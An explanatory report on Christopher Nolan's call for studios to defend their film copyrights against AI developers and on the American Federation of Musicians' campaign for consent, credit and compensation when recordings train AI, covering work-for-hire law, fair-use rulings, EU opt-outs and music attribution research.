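# Christopher Nolan's Call for Studio Accountability on AI and the Musicians' "Human Made, Human Paid" Campaign

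## The two unions, the commentary and who owns a film or a recording

In the autumn of 2026 two American entertainment unions, one for musicians and one for film and television directors, pressed their members' employers over the use of recordings and films in AI. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026), the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) launched a campaign of that name on 20 October. It asks for consent, credit and compensation when record labels license recordings to AI companies. On 7 November, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026) reported that the film director Christopher Nolan, president of the Directors Guild of America (DGA), wants to hold the studios to account for protecting their copyrights. Three days later, The Trichordist published *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid, and the Rights*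 (2026), a commentary that connected the two positions.

The site's editor argues there that directors and musicians are in much the same position, since companies own the copyrights in their work and now bargain with AI developers. The editor adds that a person's name, likeness, voice and identity fall under laws separate from copyright, so a label or studio cannot license them merely because it owns the work. The Trichordist campaigns for artists (its tagline includes the hashtag #StopArtistExploitation), so its statements about the law come from an advocate.

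### The unions and the companies across the table

The AFM dates from 1896 and represents instrumental players in the United States and Canada, from symphony orchestras and theatre pits to recording studios. The union's campaign website, *Human Made Human Paid*, gives its membership as 70,000. Houghton (2026), in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, and the Labor Heritage Foundation both put it above 80,000, but the union's own figure is probably more reliable. Houghton also writes that the campaign covers vocalists, but singers on major-label records generally work under a different contract, which the performers' union SAG-AFTRA negotiates. This division matters to the commentary's argument about identity because most listeners can identify a singer by voice more readily than a guitarist by playing.

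The AFM's main contract for recordings is the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), which it negotiates with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. According to the AFM (2026), the agreement sets the essential terms on which those labels hire musicians to make recordings. Talks on a new version began in Los Angeles in January 2026 and continued in New York in March, when the union rallied its supporters in Times Square. The next round was due on 3 November, two weeks after the campaign's launch. In a report on the rally written for the union's New York local, Elsila (2026) said that the four labels together own most recorded popular music, including tens of thousands of hours that AFM members played on.

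Many musicians are not covered by this contract, so whatever the AFM wins in the SRLA will not automatically reach them. Relix's *Independent Musicians Submit “We Need a Union” Petition* quotes a letter to the AFM's president, Tino Gagliardi, in which the signatories complain that the union never challenged the major labels to extend benefits to the independent recordings those labels distribute.

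The DGA is younger and smaller. A group of well-known directors founded it in 1936, and by its own count it now has more than 19,500 members, including assistant directors, unit production managers and stage managers as well as directors. It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios and streaming services. ABC News' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026) reported a tentative agreement in June, after four weeks of talks. It was the DGA's first under Nolan, who had become president the previous September. The DGA (2026) announced on 26 June that members had ratified the agreement, and its term began on 1 July.

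When the commentary compared the two unions, the musicians were still negotiating and the directors had a new four-year contract. The musicians' three demands are proposals for contract language. Nolan's complaint was about how energetically studios defend their own property, and a labour contract settles that only in part.

### Copyright and the people who make the work

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly perform it, subject to exceptions. The right arises as soon as someone fixes the work in a lasting form, such as a page, a tape or a file. The owner can keep the right, sell it or license parts of it separately. *Copyright Developments in the Law* observes that entire industries depend on the ability to transfer these rights and on the presumption that each work has a human author.

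The legal author and first copyright owner of a work made for hire is the employer or commissioning company, not the person who made it. Under US law since 1978, a work qualifies if an employee creates it as part of the job, or if a company commissions it under a signed agreement and it belongs to one of the kinds listed in the statute. The list includes contributions to films but not sound recordings as such, which Congress added in 1999 and removed the next year after recording artists objected. A label that wants to count as the author of a recording therefore has a stronger claim if it can show that the players were its employees. Otherwise, it takes an assignment of whatever rights they had. In an earlier piece, *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), The Trichordist calls the SRLA a work-for-hire agreement. The site therefore concedes, in its case against the labels, that they own the recordings.

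How a copyright was acquired affects whether the person who made the work can get it back. In many cases, US law lets an author who signed a copyright away reclaim it after some decades, but someone who made a work for hire can't do this because they never owned the copyright.

A record carries two copyrights. One covers the song's melody and words, and first belongs to the songwriter, who often assigns it to a music publisher. The other covers the master, the recording of a particular performance, and usually belongs to a record label. If another singer records the song, the result is a new master of the same song.

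Performers on a record also fall into two groups. The featured artist is named on the cover and typically has a royalty contract with the label. The others are session musicians, who are hired to play on the recording, usually for a fee that does not depend on sales. SAG-AFTRA (2025), the singers' union, makes the same distinction in a bulletin on AI terms for sound recordings. It refers "royalty artists" to their own royalty agreements and sets a minimum per project, which can be negotiated upwards, for "non-royalty artists", the session singers.

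In film and television, residuals are the main form of later payment. Union contracts require them when a company reuses a film or programme after its first release. The DGA says that residuals come from uses such as television reruns, basic cable, home video and digital exploitation, and bring its members more than $300 million a year.

### Training, fair use and publicity

Developers train a generative AI model on large numbers of existing works so that it can produce new text, images, video or music. They first collect copies of the works. A computer then goes through the copies many times, typically hiding or corrupting part of each one and having the model predict what is missing. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the next prediction more accurate. The finished model is a very large set of these numbers, and it can generate music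 that appears in none of the recordings it was trained on. Copyright becomes relevant at the first step because collecting the works means making copies.

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. If a court accepts the defence for AI training, the developer needs no licence, so there is no licence fee for anyone to share.

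The right of publicity under US state law lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. It attaches to the person rather than the work, and its scope varies by state.

### A guitarist and a director

Suppose a guitarist spent an afternoon in a Los Angeles studio in 1975, playing on a singer's album under the union contract then in force. The songwriter or their publisher owns the song, while the label owns the recording. Federal copyright began covering new sound recordings in February 1972, so it covers this one, and the statute in force in 1975 already treated the employer as the author of a work made for hire. If another company has since bought the label, it very likely acquired the master with the rest of the catalogue.

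A session guitarist is paid a fee at union scale and, as a rule, receives no royalties on sales, unlike the featured singer. The AFM's contracts provide for further payment when a label puts a recording to certain other uses, and the union argues that AI licensing is one of them. Congress has also given session players and other non-featured musicians 2.5 per cent of the royalties that satellite and internet radio services pay under the statutory licence, compared with 45 per cent for featured artists. No comparable split exists for AI training, where the label and the developer agree the price in private.

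If an AI company then licenses the label's catalogue, the label signs for the master and the publisher has to sign separately for the song. The guitarist holds no copyright, so nobody needs his signature to transfer one, but his playing still goes into the training data. His name may go in too if the developer pairs each recording with its credits, and a user may then type that name into a prompt and ask for a solo in his style. The Trichordist uses two real guitarists, Jay Graydon and Skunk Baxter, to make the point that owning a recording of a musician does not by itself give a company ownership of his name or identity.

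The label owns the sounds recorded on the tape that afternoon. Copyright does not cover a manner of playing, so neither the label nor the guitarist owns his style under copyright, and the label could not sell it. Any claim he has must come from the contract he worked under or from the law that protects his identity.

Film directors are in a similar position on ownership. A production company hires the director under an agreement that makes the film a work for hire, so the studio becomes its legal author. In remarks quoted in *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, Nolan said that, with very few exceptions, guild members do not hold the copyrights in their films. In exchange, the director gets a salary, a credit, residuals and a guaranteed period to edit the first version without interference. An AI company that wants the studio's library therefore deals with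 the studio rather than the director.

A director could not simply assume that a licence to train AI on a film would bring a residual. The DGA describes residuals as payments for the "distribution or exhibition" of a film beyond its initial release, and training a model on a film does not show it to an audience. Whether the director received a residual would depend on the wording of the contract. The two examples also differ in how directly the person appears in the work. The guitarist can be heard on the record, whereas the director of a feature film normally appears in it only as a name in the credits, and hundreds of other people shaped what is on the screen.

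### Licence, money and identity

The dispute mixes three questions that have different answers in law. Who may license the work depends on who owns the copyright, and in both examples that is the company. The AFM can accept this, because a label can have the right to license a recording and still owe the musicians for it. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union is suing Universal and Warner, alleging that they broke a collective bargaining agreement when they licensed recordings to two AI companies without compensating the musicians.

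Contracts therefore determine who shares the money, except in the few cases where Congress has fixed a division. Bargaining can change who gets a share without transferring any copyright.

State law and the contracts a performer has signed mainly determine who controls the performer's identity. A label might pay its session players generously out of an AI deal and still lack permission to let the developer sell music under their names. A developer may also have trained on a musician's recordings without ever using his name or voice.

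The campaign's demand for "consent" involves both the imitation of performers and the licensing of their recorded work. On its website, the AFM explains "consent" with the slogan "No replication without authorization!", which concerns imitation. Houghton describes the same demand as covering a right to refuse the use of recorded performances for training, which concerns licensing. A contract could grant musicians one of these protections without the other.

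## Nolan's argument that studios must protect their copyrights

Nolan set out the guild's position on the podcast Hollywood Insiders in November 2026. He argued that directors depend on copyrights they do not own and that only the owners can defend. Lindsay quotes him as saying that the guild is focused on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights" because "we can't do that."

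*Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations* reports that Nolan called AI a "catchall term" and complained that its breadth lets companies avoid responsibility for what they make. He said that "these companies hide behind fair-use provisions", predicted that the defence would not hold up in court, and said protecting films was "down to the studios". His own film *The Odyssey*, which Universal released in July 2026, carries a notice against its use as training data.

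Others in Hollywood share his complaint about the word "AI." Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, described a private group that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and the American Film Institute's Susan Ruskin had convened since 2023. It first publicly proposed that the industry stop treating all AI as the same thing, since the term covers both a familiar editing tool and a machine-generated performance that replaces an actor. The group wants a separate category for generative tools that stay under close human control, partly so that filmmakers can use them with a clear conscience. Nolan is concerned with blame and wants people to be able to say which company did what.

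In July 2026, while promoting *The Odyssey*, Nolan had talked about AI more as a filmmaker than as a union president. *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (Dunn, 2026) describes an exchange in which a French interviewer compared AI to the Trojan horse and Nolan replied, "Everyone knows the Greeks are inside it." He was encouraged that people his children's age dismissed AI videos as "slop", and called this "a very healthy skepticism". *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that he thought the technology was arriving at the worst moment for Hollywood. These views fit with his habit of shooting on film and avoiding computer effects where he can, but the copyright argument doesn't depend on them, because a director who used AI tools every day would have the same reason to want the studio's library defended.

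### Who is hiding behind fair use

The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026) quotes another of Nolan's podcast remarks, in which he objects to people who portray AI as a "Frankenstein's monster that can get out of control" so that nobody has to answer for it. The commentary inserts "Studios" in square brackets as the subject of the sentence, which would lead readers to think Nolan was accusing the studios of dodging responsibility.

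The insertion is almost certainly a mistake. In the fuller quotation, Nolan is talking about companies that rely on fair use. AI developers need fair use because they copy other people's films, whereas a studio doesn't need it to use films it owns. *Франкенштейн от IT*, on the Russian site Фильм Про, cites the same Deadline report as the commentary and also applies the remark to technology companies.

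The two groups overlap somewhat. The list of companies attached to the directors' 2026 agreement, which the AMPTP (2026) published, includes Amazon Studios and Apple Studios, whose parent companies develop generative AI. Nolan could have had such companies in mind as well, but that complaint would be about them as developers and would not extend to Universal or Paramount.

Once the subject is corrected, Nolan is accusing AI developers of evading responsibility and asking the studios to act against them. The commentary's version makes his position sound much closer to that of the musicians' union than it is, because the AFM's complaint is against the record labels themselves, and it is suing over AI licences they have already granted. Nolan's main quotation, about holding studios to account, is accurate. It supports the commentary's broader point that directors and musicians both depend on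 companies that own their work, but not the idea that the two unions have the same grievance.

### Residuals and the right to sue

Nolan argues that the guild has to press studios to enforce their copyrights, because directors' residuals depend on how studios exploit those copyrights and only the owner can enforce them.

Nolan's concern about residuals predates the podcast, as the report of his November remarks also recalls what he said about them in 2025. The link he draws between copyright enforcement and residuals is sound where a residual is a percentage of what the company earns from reusing a film. If AI-made imitations draw away buyers, both the company and the director earn less. Other residuals are fixed sums. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* explains that under the 2026 agreement, when a film made for one streaming service moves to another, the studio must keep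 paying the higher fixed residual and cannot switch to one based on gross receipts. Weak enforcement is a slower and less certain threat to directors who receive fixed residuals, because those payments do not shrink when viewers watch AI videos instead, at least until the service decides the film is no longer worth showing.

The claim that only owners can enforce a copyright is largely accurate under US law. The Copyright Act gives the right to sue to the "legal or beneficial owner" of an exclusive right. A beneficial owner is typically an author who transferred the copyright in return for royalties. A director who receives residuals might hope to qualify, but the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled out that argument in *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003). A composer had written music for the television series *Remington Steele* as work made for hire, with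 a right to royalties. The court held that he could not sue for infringement because he had never owned the copyright.

In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the same court ruled that a copyright owner cannot transfer the right to sue for infringement, even to the person who made the work, without also transferring an exclusive right in it. A production company, Frank & Bob Films II, had assigned the writer of a television film its claim that Sony had copied the film, but kept the copyright. A studio that wanted the DGA to bring infringement cases would therefore have to give the guild an exclusive right in the work, which no studio has an obvious reason to do.

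So the guild does have to go through the studios, but it may not be able to make them act. A copyright owner can ignore an infringer without losing the copyright, and no general rule of US law obliges it to sue for the benefit of people who receive residuals. A union could try to write such a duty into its contract, but the DGA's (2026) list of highlights from its new agreement mentions neither a duty to sue infringers nor a power to veto a licence. Federal labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith with a union over pay and working conditions, but it expressly does not require either side to agree to anything.

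The remaining options are persuasion, publicity and the next negotiation, but the current contract runs until the middle of 2030. Nolan's commercial record may help, since a studio that wants his next film has reason to listen when he complains about enforcement. An assistant director who receives residuals has no comparable influence. But Nolan has more bargaining power over his own films than over the industry's litigation policy.

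### The directors' 2026 contract

The DGA has won more control over how studios use AI to make films than over what they do with finished ones. Much of that control dates from 2023. The DGA says the new agreement renews that year's AI safeguards, which require that a person continue to perform members' work. The AMPTP's copy of the agreement likewise renews all side letters, the supplementary documents that contained such terms, unless the parties expressly agreed otherwise.

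The 2023 terms barred studios from using generative AI in connection with a film's creative elements "without consultation" with the director. Some members quickly objected to that phrase, as TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported. The phrase was weak because a studio could consult the director and then overrule them. The guild also secured twice-yearly meetings with the studios on future uses of AI, and members ratified the contract with 87 per cent approval, as TheWrap's *DGA Members Vote to Ratify New Contract With 87% Approval* reported.

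The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors working on set, states that an employer still cannot use generative AI in connection with the creative elements of a picture "without consulting you". For 2026, the guild added the principle that the director acts as director whether a camera or a computer produced the images, which it sums up as "footage is footage". A companion guide to preparing an episode, also titled *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), adds that directors may take part in all creative elements "regardless of the technology used".

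In its announcement, the guild called this the director's "control over AI-generated footage", which probably overstates it. The principle gives a director the same authority over generated images as over filmed ones, and on most productions the studio still has the last word on the finished film. But the principle stops a producer from arguing that a generated scene falls outside the director's job. This is a real gain, because a studio might otherwise have commissioned such scenes from an effects company without the director ever seeing them.

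TheWrap also reported that studios must now tell directors during employment negotiations whether and how they will use AI on the project. Directors can then decide whether to take the job. The contract also creates an employer-funded training programme, and *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* describes its purpose as teaching members to use AI. The guild therefore expects some members to use the technology, although its president avoids it.

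The contract offers much less protection for finished films. Studios that license material for AI training must meet the guild and bargain over any compensation that may be due to its members, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, which notes that the actors' and writers' unions have similar terms. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison by the employment-law firm Jackson Lewis, confirms that the directors' agreement adds transparency obligations when studios license covered work to train commercial AI systems. Neither account mentions a fixed rate, a percentage or a right to refuse.

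In negotiations with the guild, the studios had refused to discuss sharing revenue from AI models offered to the public, insiders told TheWrap. The studios argued that they had not yet earned tangible income from licensing to AI companies and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals.

### Suing one developer and licensing another

By the time Nolan spoke, some studios had already done what he was asking. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in a Los Angeles federal court in June 2025. They alleged that Midjourney had copied their films and programmes for training and that its service produced recognisable pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Midjourney argued fair use in its answer and pointed out that its subscribers included people with studio email addresses. Warner Bros. Discovery also sued Midjourney that September, and in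 the same month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo.

The studio that later released *The Odyssey* had already sued Midjourney, so Nolan's demand makes more sense as pressure to continue and widen enforcement than as a claim that nobody was enforcing anything. Netflix, Amazon, Paramount and Sony's Columbia Pictures were not plaintiffs in those three suits, though all of them have companies on the list attached to the guild's agreement. Studios may also be tempted to settle on terms that suit them and leave the directors out.

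Licensing had begun even earlier, in September 2024, when Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library for the studio's own use. Such a model might save Lionsgate money on storyboards or effects without producing a licence fee that a guild could claim a share of.

In December 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company. The licence did not cover actors' likenesses or voices. TheWrap reported that the partnership collapsed in 2026 after OpenAI shut Sora down. The collapse helps explain why the studios could tell the DGA that AI licensing was not yet a tangible business, and even the announced terms had Disney putting money into OpenAI.

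Disney's two decisions are consistent with each other. A company that wants to sell licences has good reason to sue those who use its work without paying, because developers will pay little for permission they can do without. The record labels also sued the music generators Suno and Udio before making deals with them. If the studios did everything Nolan asked and won, they would probably license more work for AI, at higher prices.

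Nolan's argument is awkward for the DGA because protecting a copyright can mean either keeping a film away from AI developers or charging them for it, and directors may feel very differently about the two. Under the present contract, a director has no assured income from a training licence but could lose work or residuals if the resulting model competes with human-made films, so refusal is safer for most members. A guaranteed share of the fees would give them a reason to want licences, but it would also make it harder for their union to object to them. The DGA has not had to choose between seeking a share and keeping its freedom to object, because the studios declined to discuss a share.

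Copyright enforcement also could not stop every AI film. In July 2026, *Christopher Nolan: 'AI is a transparent Trojan horse'* reported that Elon Musk planned to make a full-length AI version of *The Odyssey* by the end of the year. Universal could not object to another film about Odysseus, because Homer's poem is in the public domain and anyone may adapt it. It could object if the new film copied Nolan's dialogue, shots or designs, and it might object to the use of his film in training.

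### The notice on *The Odyssey*

In 2025, Universal began adding a notice to its films' credits that the film "may not be used to train AI", and *The Odyssey* carries one too. The notice's effect differs a good deal between the United States and Europe.

US copyright law has no procedure for opting out of AI training. A film has full protection without any notice, and watching the credits does not mean agreeing to a contract. A notice objecting to AI training does not change whether training on the film infringes copyright or is fair use.

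The notice might still matter in a lawsuit, because it would make it harder for a developer to claim that it didn't know the studio objected. That could help prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum statutory damages for a registered work from $30,000 to $150,000. US law also forbids people to remove certain information attached to a work, including the terms for its use, if they know or should know that this will help or hide an infringement. A developer that stripped the credits from millions of films before training might face such a claim, though the studio would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known this. Technical locks probably give studios more practical protection, because a separate federal law prohibits breaking the encryption on a disc or a stream, and a developer can breach it without reading any credits.

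In the European Union, a notice can change whether the copying is lawful. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. European courts and the EU's AI Act have generally treated this exception as relevant to AI training. A rightholder can withdraw a work from the exception by expressly reserving the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works publicly available online. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

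A sentence at the end of a film expressly reserves the studio's rights, but a computer collecting videos may have copied the whole file before any software reads that sentence. The case law is discouraging for studios that rely on plain text. A photographer sued the German organisation LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency website in 2021 while building a dataset. The website's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, holding among other things that the photographer had not shown that software in 2021 could have read and acted on such a reservation.

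Current systems read text on a screen far better than those of 2021 did, so a court might accept an end-credit notice today. Universal's legal position would be stronger if it also put the reservation in the film's metadata and in the code of the websites and services that carry it. For a cinema print, the credit line alone may be enough, because the directive's preamble allows other forms of declaration for works that are not online. The reservation belongs to the rightholder, so here again Nolan publicises the notice but Universal is the party that can enforce it.

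### Nolan's forecast about fair use

Nolan expects the developers' defence to fail, but the first three US rulings on the merits of fair use in AI training, all from 2025, do not clearly support that prediction.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a start-up that trained a legal search engine on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that editors attach to court decisions. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025. He found that Ross had copied the headnotes to make a competing product and that its use did not have a sufficiently different purpose from the original. The case supports Nolan only in part, because Ross's search engine returned existing court opinions rather than generating new text, and the judge stressed that the case did not involve generative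 AI. Ross appealed, and an appeals court heard argument in December 2025.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, by contrast, mostly favored the developer. Three authors sued over the use of their books to train the language model Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, because Anthropic used the books to build a model that produces different text. He also approved the company's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. He did not excuse it for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per covered work, to settle the claims over pirated books. A studio could conclude that how a developer obtained its copies may matter more than the training. Streaming services protect films with technical locks, so developers may have trouble showing that they obtained the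 films lawfully.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The thirteen authors lost because they brought almost no evidence of market dilution, the harm that worried him most. A model trained on books can produce an enormous number of competing books, which could depress sales of the originals even if no passage matches. Alsup had rejected this theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create too many competing authors.

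Chhabria's theory better fits Nolan's worry about directors' income. It would let a studio argue that large numbers of cheap generated films reduce the value of its library, without having to find copied scenes in them. The studio would still need evidence, and the effect on a well-known feature film may be hard to measure. A viewer who wants to see *The Odyssey* is less likely to accept a generated substitute than someone looking for background viewing.

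Both California judges also rejected an argument that matters to the guild, that the authors lost licence fees when companies trained on their work for free. The judges found this circular, because an owner is entitled to fees only if the use requires permission. The US Copyright Office disagreed in a May 2025 report, which said that lost licensing income can weigh against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. On that view, deals such as Lionsgate's would help studios in court as evidence of a market, which gives studios another reason to sign licences while they sue.

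The studios also have evidence that the authors lacked. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that the model gave users infringing copies of their books, and in *Kadrey* the experts could not get Meta's model to produce more than fifty words of any book. Disney and Universal included many generated pictures of their characters in their complaint against Midjourney. A court could accept that training is fair use and still find that those pictures infringe. Nolan's confidence is reasonable for that kind of claim, but the claim protects characters and scenes that a user can recognise. It would do much less for a director whose films were used to train a model in lighting or editing but did not reappear in its output.

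## Consent, credit and compensation: what the musicians ask for

The musicians' union wants labels to pay players when their recordings train an AI model, whether or not anyone can recognise those players in the output. The slogan on the campaign's website is "If AI learns, we should earn!" A session guitarist needs this protection more than a film studio does, because he has no copyright to sue over and few listeners could recognise him in a generated track.

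### The campaign and the talks

Anyone, union member or not, can sign the petition on the website. The supporters pictured there include the jazz bassist Ron Carter, the singer Samara Joy, the Broadway composer Jason Robert Brown and the band of the musical *Hamilton*. Some of them earn royalties, and Joy records for Verve, which Universal owns. Their support probably helps the union, because a label has more to lose by annoying a featured artist than by annoying a session musician.

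An earlier petition in *Stop A.I. Theft*, by the union's communications director, Follett, gave the labels two "non-negotiable" priorities: AI protection, and higher wages with better access to health care and retirement benefits. The October campaign is only about AI. Neither petition names a fee or a percentage.

The union had made the same three demands at its Times Square rally on 11 March. *Musicians Take On A.I.* (Elsila, 2026) lists the executive director of Actors' Equity, an officer of the Writers Guild of America East and Congressman Jerry Nadler among those who came. Five Borough Brass played under a union contract.

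By then the existing agreement was running on an extension. The Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* gives its original expiry date as 31 January 2026, with rates extended to 31 July. The campaign's website still listed the 3 November round of talks as upcoming three days after it was due, and neither side appears to have announced a new agreement since. Under US labour law, an employer must generally keep most existing terms while it bargains for a new contract, so session fees do not lapse when the agreement expires, although a union's promise not to strike usually does.

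The campaign says it does not oppose the technology. "We don't want to stop the advancement of technology," Will Wells, a composer and member of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), told Houghton. The Union of Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW), however, demands that streaming platforms reject generated music outright. The AFM's recording contract already counts anyone who causes a computer or synthesizer to produce music as a musician, according to the union's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026). A union could argue that this definition covers a person who operates a music generator on a label's session.

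The AFM told members in March that its first priority was protecting them from "AI displacement", but payment for training does little to prevent it. A guitarist who receives a cheque from an AI licence can still lose his next session to the model. Of the three demands, only consent could keep recordings away from a developer altogether.

### Consent

The right of refusal that Houghton describes covers clones of a voice or instrument as well as training. Elsila writes more loosely that musicians should be able to "opt in or out". Under an opt-in rule, a label must leave out every recording whose players do not answer, whereas under an opt-out rule it may use all of those recordings. Many players on a catalogue that goes back decades have retired, moved or died, so the default would determine whether a label could use much of it.

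Suppose, using invented probabilities, that twenty musicians played on a track and all of them must agree. If each is 95 per cent likely to say yes, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty agree is only 36 per cent. If each is 99 per cent likely, the chance is 82 per cent. A single refusal would also deprive the other nineteen of payment. The label could not always solve this by cutting the objector out of the recording. Software can now separate a drum kit from a finished mix fairly well, but it cannot reliably remove one violinist from a section of twelve.

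The union could instead consent for everyone, and the singers' union has already done something similar for advertising. Under SAG-AFTRA's memorandum of agreement for sound recordings, session singers "shall be considered to have provided consent" when a label licenses a recording for a commercial, and in return they receive at least the minimum pay. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved* (2024) describes a stricter rule for digital replicas, which requires the label to get the singer's separate consent before releasing a recording that uses one.

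That division would suit instrumentalists too. A replica imitates one person, who can be asked for consent, while a training licence may cover a million recordings. Collective consent is probably the only workable kind for training, but musicians would lose the individual right of refusal that Houghton describes, so a player who objects to AI on principle would be bound by whatever the union signed.

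The contract would also need a rule for musicians who have died. It could let their heirs decide, or the union if nobody can find any heirs. An employer's legal duty to bargain generally covers only current employees, so the labels might argue that they don't have to discuss consent for retired musicians, such as players who stopped recording in 1990.

Musicians can keep a performance out of a model only if the developer asks for their consent before training. Once the model is trained, the only reliable way to remove one guitarist's influence is to train it again without his recordings. A developer could still require his permission for some outputs, for instance by blocking prompts that contain his name until he agrees, but his playing would continue to influence what the model produces.

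Elsila argues that musicians have leverage because AI companies need millions of recordings: "If your music isn't in the corpus, then A.I. can't exploit it." Musicians do have some leverage as a group, though less than Elsila suggests, but a single musician has almost none because a developer would never notice one guitarist's absence. Developers can buy recordings made outside the union, and the labels alleged that Suno and Udio had copied enormous numbers of their tracks without permission. If courts hold that such copying is fair use, developers can ignore a musician's refusal.

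### Credit

On the campaign's website, musicians ask to be named "if our work is used to train", and Houghton likewise describes attribution for recordings that go into datasets or serve as inputs to a model. A list of the recordings and their players would satisfy this demand for credit, without anyone having to work out which recordings influenced a particular generated song.

The record industry's own proposal for transparency would give musicians none of this. According to Smithsonian Magazine, trade bodies for the record companies want to mark songs with an upper-case "AI" if a machine made all or most of the creative elements. The scheme's other mark is a lower-case "ai". Listeners would learn about AI's role in a song, but not whose playing trained the system.

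For sessions under the union contract, the information for a list should exist. The session leader keeps track of the song titles and the parts each musician played. The employer then fills in a B-4 form, which both sign, and sends copies to the union local and the pension fund. But a label that has bought smaller labels may not have all their old forms, and many 1960s albums named no session players on the sleeve. Some sessions never went through the union. The form also lists everyone who played at the session, including musicians whose parts the producer may have dropped from the final mix.

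Newer paperwork also seems to have problems. In AFM Local 47's *SLRA Negotiations Report*, Caleb Vaughn, who represents rank-and-file musicians in the talks, puts "modernized payment and record-keeping systems" first among his priorities. Credit matters mostly because it helps musicians get paid. A musician could search a list of eight million names to find out whether a label owed him money. The list would be safer stored separately from the training files, since a model that learns names alongside recordings may also learn to respond to those names.

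### Tracing a generated song to its sources

Elsila goes beyond the demand for credit and says that an AI version of a musician's riff "couldn't have existed" without that musician's work. If researchers could measure that dependence, they could credit musicians for what a model produces as well as for the work it was trained on, and labels could divide money accordingly. So far researchers can only estimate it, and different methods may give different results.

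The simplest method is to compare how recordings sound. In *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024), Julia Barnett, Hugo Flores Garcia and Bryan Pardo converted audio clips into lists of numbers, with similar lists for clips that sound alike. They searched the 5 million clips used to train a music generator called VampNet for the closest matches to a given piece, and checked the results with human listeners. This method finds recordings that sound similar, but the model may not have relied on them. A generated twelve-bar blues will resemble thousands of blues records, including many the model never processed.

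A second method estimates what would have happened if the model had been trained without a given piece. Junwei Deng, Shiyuan Zhang and Jiaqi Ma, in *Computational Copyright* (2023), applied it to a model trained on piano performances and proposed paying royalties in proportion to the estimated influence. Researchers can check such an estimate by retraining the model without the piece and comparing the results. This is practical for a small model, but testing every recording in a catalogue of one million would take a million training runs.

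Woosung Choi and colleagues at Sony tried a method that needs less computation in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). They adjusted the model until it became worse at producing a particular generated track. They then looked for the training recordings on which the model had also become worse, on the theory that these had contributed most to the track. The method worked consistently enough on a large text-to-music model for them to call it feasible. But nobody knows whether its scores would divide royalties fairly, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with.

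Close copies would be easy to credit, but they seem to be rare. In 2023, Google researchers gave their MusicLM system the openings of pieces from its training data and checked whether it reproduced what came next. It did so exactly for a tiny fraction and approximately for about 1 per cent. That was one older model, and training repeatedly on the same famous songs might produce more copies. Usually, though, a generated song depends slightly on each of a great many recordings. Elsila's claim is true of the whole catalogue but probably false of almost any single riff, since the model would have produced something very similar without that riff.

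Tracing a generated song to the recordings it drew on would not show how much each session player contributed, even if the attribution were perfect. If the song drew heavily on one track, the label would still have to decide how much of that influence to credit to the drummer.

### Compensation

Houghton lists a share of revenue, licensing fees and residual royalties under this demand, but leaves open how the money would reach musicians. The current contract offers some models. Under it, a session musician earns a basic $488.29 for a three-hour session that yields up to fifteen minutes of music. The label later pays a small percentage of its sales and streaming revenue into funds, not directly to the musicians on a given track. When it licenses a recording for sampling, it generally pays one of those funds a flat $400 for the first sample and $250 for each additional one.

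A flat fee is easy to administer but hard to fit to a bulk licence. In a hypothetical deal where an AI company paid a label $10 million to train on one million recordings, the sampling rate of $400 a recording would require the label to pay out $400 million, forty times what it received. No label would sign such a licence. Their refusal may appeal to musicians who want to stop training, but it would earn them nothing.

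Suppose instead that the contract sets aside 10 per cent of the same licence fee for musicians, and that eight of them played on each track. The musicians' share is $1 million, or $1 per recording, so each player gets 12.5 cents per recording. A guitarist who played on 500 of the recordings would receive $62.50. He would have to have played on more than 3,900 of them to earn today's fee for one session.

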